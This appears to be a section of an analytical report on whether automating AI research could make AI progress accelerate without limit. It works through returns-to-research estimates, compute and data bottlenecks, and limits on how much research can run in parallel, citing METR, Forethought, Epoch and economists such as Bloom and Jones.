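METR is confident that bigger training runs, the obvious alternative to AI assistance, don't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because growth in training compute had not sped up. Its published conclusion doesn't address whether researchers also had more compute for experiments.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so chips may matter more for finding better methods than for making the final model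 bigger.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives some of the comparisons. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 and scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A large part of the improvement in these models must have come after pretraining. Better ideas weren't necessarily responsible, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and a developer can get larger gains by doing more of it.

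Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. Karpathy estimated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2026. Better hardware accounts for some of that fall, so the algorithmic gain must have been smaller. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency alone improved about sixfold a year. Part of the difference may be that matching a simple model from 2019 doesn't capture gains from newer methods that help only with harder problems. Neither estimate separates AI's contribution from people's.

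METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration, and that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR arrived at 80%. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, wrote in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

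METR also thinks Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. METR told Anthropic that the company's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

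These findings offer a rough test of the competing conversions. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula would require a researcher uplift of about four to produce that, a third of the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff claimed in October. An uplift of four is believable, given how much people have overestimated such gains before. With the lower exponent implied by Anthropic's April statement, it would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and even a twelvefold gain would give only 1.6. The test therefore favours Greenblatt's conversion, but it doesn't settle the dispute because METR's range is wide enough to allow either figure. Kaplan's evidence also favours Greenblatt's conversion. If better algorithms supply 80% of progress instead of two-thirds, the uplift needed to double the overall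 pace falls from 5.3 to about 4.4.

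## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, perhaps enough to double the pace at which its models improve, but the pace won't necessarily double again. Faster research brings the next improvement sooner, but that improvement takes more work if researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

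### Diminishing returns

Computer chips are the best-known case of research getting harder. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

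In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the pay of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, so the growth each researcher could sustain fell by 6.8% a year on average. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. A narrower count, based on each firm's share of semiconductor patents, gives an eightfold fall, while Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall. The Intel figure is misleading because the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the figure mostly reflects how much Intel grew.

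Research has become harder in other fields too. The growth in crop yields per researcher fell by about 5% a year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows somewhat more slowly than it did then.

The chip data don't support the conclusion that AI research must also slow down, whoever does it. Density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so density doubled roughly five times for every doubling of effort. Chips became harder to improve, but much more slowly than they improved. If a chip twice as dense could have done the work of twice as many chip researchers, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the need for it, and progress would have accelerated. Chips couldn't do research, so the industry had to keep hiring researchers.

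### The growth equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation based on one that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

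growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Suppose λ and β are both 1. When software quality doubles, the growth rate halves unless research effort doubles too. If β were a half, effort would need to rise by 41% to keep growth steady. In general, each doubling of effort keeps growth steady through λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. For chips it was about five by the rough calculation above, which counts spending on equipment as well as people. A figure for labour alone would be lower.

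While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring, and better software doesn't automatically increase it. Full automation would tie *E* to *A*. If new software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so effort doubles whenever software quality does. Replacing *E* with *A* gives:

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI workforce never stops growing.

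Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling also provides twice as many AIs to write papers, so progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

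Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on *A* in the equation for dA/dt once AI does all the research. Ord's *r* and the ratio λ/β are above 1 in the same cases, but they can differ in size. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's *r* is 1.5. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, both happen to be about 1.39, which makes them even easier to confuse.

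### The size of an AI workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate that, for OpenAI's chips, *E* would be roughly 20 million researchers at the moment of full automation. How *E* would grow afterwards is a separate question.

Forethought also reached large numbers, but it started from the computing power used for training. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that switched its training chips to running the finished model could have run hundreds of thousands of copies in early 2025, each producing about ten words a second. Forethought expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems.

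These numbers could greatly overstate the workforce at first. Recent models do better when they think for longer, and the first AI to match human experts at everything might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the thinking time needed to fall soon afterwards as software becomes more efficient.

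The growth equation gives unrealistic results when the workforce jumps suddenly. If λ were 1, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make software improve 10,000 times as fast, and a doubling that now takes four and a half months would take about 20 minutes. Many experiments take longer than that to run. Analysts therefore choose a starting speed by judgement. Forethought's rough guess was that the doubling time for software efficiency would fall from six months to a month or two. Chan and colleagues more cautiously start their calculation at today's pace.

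### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. If software quality doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, *r* would be about 2.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured software quality by how efficiently developers could train a model to a given level of performance. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean fully automated research accelerates. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

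Forethought used earlier estimates of *r* from Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources), 1.6 for reducing the data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms rose by a median of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Forethought warns against putting much weight on this number, and rightly, because most programmers don't invent algorithms.

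Most of these values are above 1, but they aren't independent confirmations. Ho and Whitfill's figures and most of Forethought's come from the same research group, which used similar methods and similar counts of researchers. A mistake in those counts would probably affect all of these figures. The values also vary. Chess programs are software that people worked on for decades, yet the central estimate for them suggests that progress would have slowed even if the programs had been able to do the research themselves.

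### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They start with a doubling time of four and a half months, an estimate of how quickly software is now making training more efficient. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Adding up the first nine gives:

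4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be slightly more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. The software would be 512 times better by this measure. At a constant pace, the same nine doublings would take more than three years.

If β stays at 1.01 but λ is 0.71, *r* falls to 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

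| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Software improvement after 17 months | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 512-fold | About 12 days |
| 1 | 100% | About 14-fold | 4.5 months |
| 0.7 | 123% | About 8-fold | 8.5 months |

All three values of *r* are well within the range of the estimates. In the bottom row, even with automated research, software would be improving at only about half the current rate after 17 months.

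Progress could still be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which automation first cuts the doubling time to one month and *r* is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, which Forethought judges roughly comparable to recent annual progress from software, hardware and spending combined. People may therefore have little time to prepare, even though progress is slowing.

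The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists more often assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 as their benchmark and test 0.75 as an alternative, though they mention work suggesting that it could exceed 1 if researchers learn enough from each other. When software and effort both grow steadily, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from their growth rates much better than either number alone. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months.

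### What could bias the estimates

Computing power used for AI grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover, so some of what looks like better software may come from more chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have gained less from inventing it. Because *r* is the growth of software divided by the growth of effort, it falls by whatever share of the progress was due to compute. If that share were 28%, an *r* of 1.39 would fall to 1.

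Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which improvements to pretraining were worth a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the gap, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew they would soon have more chips. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have looked for different methods, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

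Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most cover pretraining but leave out post-training and the tools and instructions that developers add to a finished model. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much as using five times more training compute. It guesses that including these gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities, rather than just getting old ones with less compute, could raise it by another factor of two.

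After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4 when compute is growing, and between 0.5 and 2 when it is fixed. The second range applies to an explosion driven by software alone, and 1 is well inside it. The adjustments are educated guesses, and each is large enough to change whether *r* is above 1.

Counting authors is a poor way to measure effort. Computer vision has exchanged ideas with other fields, so a narrow count leaves out people who helped and a broad one includes people who didn't. Leaving people out changes *r* only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. If a count misses half the researchers but that half grew as quickly as the rest, *r* comes out the same. If AI companies hired quickly while publishing less, a count of authors would miss much of the growth in effort and make *r* too high. If the count left out academics in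 neighbouring fields whose numbers grew slowly, *r* would be too low.

It is also unclear what *A* should measure. The size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running a model, but the existing estimates of *r* are based on the cost of training one. These costs can change at very different rates. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware accounts for some of that drop. If running costs fall faster than training costs, the workforce could grow faster than the 17-month calculation assumes.

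Neither kind of efficiency is the same as intelligence. Ord points out that a model in which better software only allows more copies describes a "labour explosion", where the number of researchers keeps growing but they never become cleverer. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would if that helped more. Chan and colleagues allow for smarter models, but they assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce. This assumption is too pessimistic if extra copies can't make up for a lack of ability, and too optimistic if extra intelligence does little to speed up research that mainly involves waiting for experiments.

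I find the suddenness of the change a more serious problem for the calculation than any of these.

 

Bloom and colleagues note that researchers should duplicate more of each other's work when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so λ should be lower in the short run. The estimates of *r* come from years or decades of fairly gradual growth, whereas an automated workforce could grow many times over in months. Economists have mostly tested the equation on economies growing by a few per cent a year. If rapid growth pushed λ down to 0.7 while β stayed near 1, *r* would be below 1, whatever its historical estimates.

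Even an *r* well above 1 would not last forever, because software must eventually reach physical limits. Some parts will reach their limits early. For example, if a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls on the rest. Forethought sees no reason why the overall limit should be only slightly above human level, since humans are just the first animals clever enough to do science.

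### Self-sustaining acceleration

The calculations so far assume that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no extra staff or chips, also applies while people are still involved:

*r* × (growth in research effort from more capable AI) × (growth in capability from better software) > 1

Each growth term is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. Under full automation, effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the product of the two growth terms is 1 and the condition becomes *r* > 1, as before.

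To estimate *r*, the economists assume that software efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments all triple each year. This gives an *r* of about 1, lower than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling the effective compute behind a model adds about 4.5 points. From these figures, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

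The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9% to their productivity. This is probably too high, because the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview, and likely overestimated how much it helped. By Greenblatt's formula, even a true fourfold gain in productivity would make research only about 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% faster per point.

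The 15% threshold is itself uncertain, because it depends on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. If research inputs triple each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Annual improvement in software efficiency | Value of *r* | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
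| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of four and a half months, or slightly more than sixfold a year. At that rate, the threshold is about the same as the 9% estimate. If the true gain is nearer 5%, the feedback falls short in every row. The conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore reasonable, but it depends more on staff having exaggerated their productivity than on the 15% figure.

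Research inputs may also be growing faster than they used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and software progress has not sped up to match, *r* is lower than the table suggests and the threshold is higher.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at four in March 2026 and at 12 in October. Taken at face value, that increase would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than about eight points above Mythos Preview. But the October answers were very weak evidence, so they don't establish that Anthropic has met the threshold.

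Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Figures on how AI companies divide their research spending would let economists estimate both *r* and AI's contribution without relying on author counts or staff polls.

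Progress could also keep accelerating without meeting this condition, because companies will keep buying chips. In Davidson and colleagues' model, economic feedback and links between research sectors can together offset diminishing returns, though economic feedback works more slowly than software feedback.

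## Limits set by computing power, data and tasks AI cannot do

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but omits most of what they need. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would still have the same chips and training data, and either could become a bottleneck. So could the time experiments take and any work that AI still can't do.

### Chips for experiments

Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips for their experiments. If the extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early, research will still go much faster. But if every idea needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

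Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips. When it is below 1 they can't, just as extra drivers can't make up for missing buses. The table uses the economists' standard formula, with researchers and chips given equal weight, to show how much total research effort rises when the number of chips stays fixed:

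| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers the company adds.

Whether a given *r*, the returns to research effort, leads to acceleration therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, fully automated research accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is 1, *r* is multiplied by researchers' weight in the formula. Greenblatt's formula for research speed has this form, with a weight of 0.55 for researchers. That would cut the *r* of 1.39 used by Chan and colleagues to about 0.76, and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate from 1.9 to barely above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Software progress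 could then explode only if improvements became easier to find as software got better, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. In the simpler of two models, which counts raw computing power, σ is 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing per researcher. That suggests chips and researchers can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

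The other model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

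The models give different results because they use different assumptions about how useful experiments are. In the raw-compute model, an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as the best AI models grow. In the frontier-experiments model, experiments must grow with the best AI models to stay useful, because a method that works on a small AI model may fail on a large one.

This also decides whether better algorithms could get around the limit, as is often argued. Forethought argues that they have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips could keep running more experiments. That works in the raw-compute model. In the frontier-experiments model the gain cancels out, because an algorithm that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a model that would once have needed twice the computing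 power, and the next experiment has to match that model.

Another way around the limit on computing power is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict what will happen at full scale from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. The ability to extrapolate would have to keep improving. AI might well improve it, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But such predictions often go wrong. For example, the supervision method developed by the team of Claude agents did not transfer cleanly to production models.

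The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier-experiments model, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

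The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. If the raw-compute model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. On balance, this evidence gives slightly more reason to worry about a compute bottleneck than to dismiss one.

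### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

If computing power stopped growing, researchers might also get less out of the ideas they already had. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

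Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

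Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before 2017, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM, which transformers then replaced. In small experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 10^22 operations, which they took as the usual size of a notable model's training run in 2023, and estimated that the transformer would be 352 times as efficient. Developers also used to put too much of any extra computing power into bigger models and too little into more data, which reduces efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. Correcting this mistake improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7 by 2023.

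The reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, and these two changes account for more than 10 of those doublings. In a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold. Under Moore's law, chips would have improved about 32-fold in a decade, so at that scale hardware would have improved faster than algorithms.

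Estimates of *r* from years of growing compute may be too high, because some of the software progress they measure may depend on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained a bigger transformer every year without inventing anything, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same algorithms would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer. If the company stopped buying chips, the apparent 63% annual improvement would also disappear.

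Good new ideas might also be harder to recognise. A method that works very well at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the existing method, so researchers who can run only small tests may abandon it.

Software progress could continue even if companies could not add more chips. The frontier companies already have an enormous number of them, so an idea as good as the transformer would bring a large gain immediately at today's scale. By the same extrapolation, the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. But a company with a fixed number of chips would lose the further gain from using the same idea in ever larger runs.

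The figures for large runs are also extrapolations from very small ones. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but the study did not test whether those gains depend on scale.

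### Data

Language models get most of their knowledge from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have also relied on experts to demonstrate difficult tasks for models, but these demonstrations will be less useful once models outperform the experts at those tasks.

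Developers can get round this with reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answers, as with programs and proofs in a formal language. AI can also help to create training environments, which are tasks that a model practises and is scored on. At a workshop held by CSET in July 2025, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than the employee could have made alone.

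Better algorithms can also get more out of each piece of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress has had this effect. If so, a shortage of text may never become a serious limit, but they also list several papers that predict one.

Biology is much harder, because testing a drug proposed by a model means waiting for cells, animals or patients to respond, and the results are often noisy. Much of the waiting is administrative. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethical approval for work on people and animals, safety approval for work on pathogens, and legal agreements between universities about sharing data, all of which can take many months. Researchers would still need these approvals even if a model could design experiments instantly.

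In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones treats the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and the strength of bottlenecks as varying from field to field. AI research looks unusually favourable on all three. It happens almost entirely on computers, and an agent that changes training code can often find out within hours whether the change helped. A data shortage might then leave AI improving rapidly at AI research but slowly at medicine.

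Choosing a research direction is the exception within AI research. Feedback is slow and practice data is scarce, which makes it more like biology than programming.

### Tasks AI cannot do

By Amdahl's law, the tasks that people still have to do limit the speed of the whole process. At an AI company, CSET mentions the research scientist's job of deciding which experiments to run on the available chips, along with work that has little to do with science, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and managing hardware.

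Adding more AI workers doesn't solve this problem, because each one contributes less as they become abundant. Economists call this "endogenous dampening." For example, if people still have to approve every experiment, the first thousand AI researchers may give them plenty of good proposals to choose from, while the next million only add to the backlog.

Davidson and colleagues argue that growth could become explosive anyway, because gains fed back through chip research and the wider economy add to those from software research. In a hypothetical case, a 10% improvement in software leads to another 7% through software research and 4% through chip research. Neither route would sustain acceleration alone, but together they add 11%, more than the original gain.

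In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model growth as depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, how much of each field's work AI has taken over, and how much of the economy's income goes to labour. Using historical estimates of these quantities, they calculate that growth would become explosive if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector. If AI did 8%, long-run growth would only double. In the model, automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns.

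The 13% figure is surprisingly low mainly because the calculation assumes that enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work, which is equivalent to setting σ to 1. This leaves out the bottleneck that sceptics have in mind. "Explosive" here means that output would in theory reach infinity at some date. In the simulation where AI automates all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, which leaves out the same bottleneck, that date comes within six years. If the feedback is only just strong enough, the date could be many decades away.

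When Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If people do 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Individual tasks can remain bottlenecks for a while, but the human share has to keep shrinking. If it got stuck at 2.5%, because of a legal requirement or a kind of judgement that AI never learned, the maximum would stay at 40 times. A permanent bottleneck of this size would prevent endless acceleration, but progress could still speed up enough to be very disruptive.

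Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do, or for how long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the same problem within AI research by including some tasks that only people can do, but it leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. A company could overcome one of these limits and immediately run into the other. The experts at CSET's workshop tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an early plateau. CSET concluded that new data might not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works.

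### Work that has to happen in sequence

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra researchers help only as far as a company can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Twice as many bakers with twice as many ovens can make twice as much bread, but a second research team adds nothing if it only repeats the first team's discovery.

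He gives the example of a factory whose engineers want to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result. A good simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

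AI research is also slowed by experiments that must run one after another. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, 50 experiments take almost a year, whether the company has a hundred researchers or a hundred million. More chips let the company run more series of experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each series. Nor can the company avoid the wait by trying every possibility at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion weights, even if each weight could take only two values, would require a structure far too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

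The growth equation has no such limit, so it gave a doubling time of 20 minutes after a sudden jump to 20 million researchers. Trammell adds a separate quantity, "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to use them.

Progress after full automation depends on how fast that ability improves. If it keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the usual calculation based on *r* still holds. If it falls behind the workforce but improves faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

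This means that an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to expect an explosion driven by software alone, though an *r* below 1 would still count against one. History provides little evidence here because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Companies have rarely had so many researchers that they ran out of different things for them to do.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their code and results without months of training. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many agents work on one project, are an early example. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to greatly increase the number of researchers a company can use at once, though there may still be a limit.

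Copies of the same current model also tend to think alike and make the same mistakes, which makes large teams of them less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This may be why the 936 agents tended to produce minor variations on existing tests, although people had also set their themes. Developers could train copies to differ, and might eventually get more variety than in a human team of the same size.

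Smarter researchers could also get round the limit by needing fewer steps. A scientist who guesses right the first time does not need the next three experiments, and Trammell's argument does not rule out AI becoming that good. His argument applies mainly to running more and more copies of an AI, which is the most commonly modelled route to an explosion.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the tools for coordinating agents and see how far that point moved. The experiment would be fairly cheap for an AI company and more informative than another estimate of *r* from old publication counts.

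### Making better chips and more of them

AI could ease a shortage of computing power by designing better chips. It could also help companies manufacture more chips and build more data centres, either by running robots or by earning the money to pay for the expansion.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense. Chip density has improved much faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so by that test chip research looks more promising than software research. Chip production depends less on new ideas than either kind of research, because each additional copy of an existing chip is as useful as the first.

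The loops that seem most likely to work are also the slowest because, as Chan and colleagues note, hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Even if an AI designed a better chip in an afternoon, it would still need a factory to make the chip and a data centre with enough electricity to run it. AI could speed up some of this work, and robots might eventually do most of it, but the robots would have to be built first.

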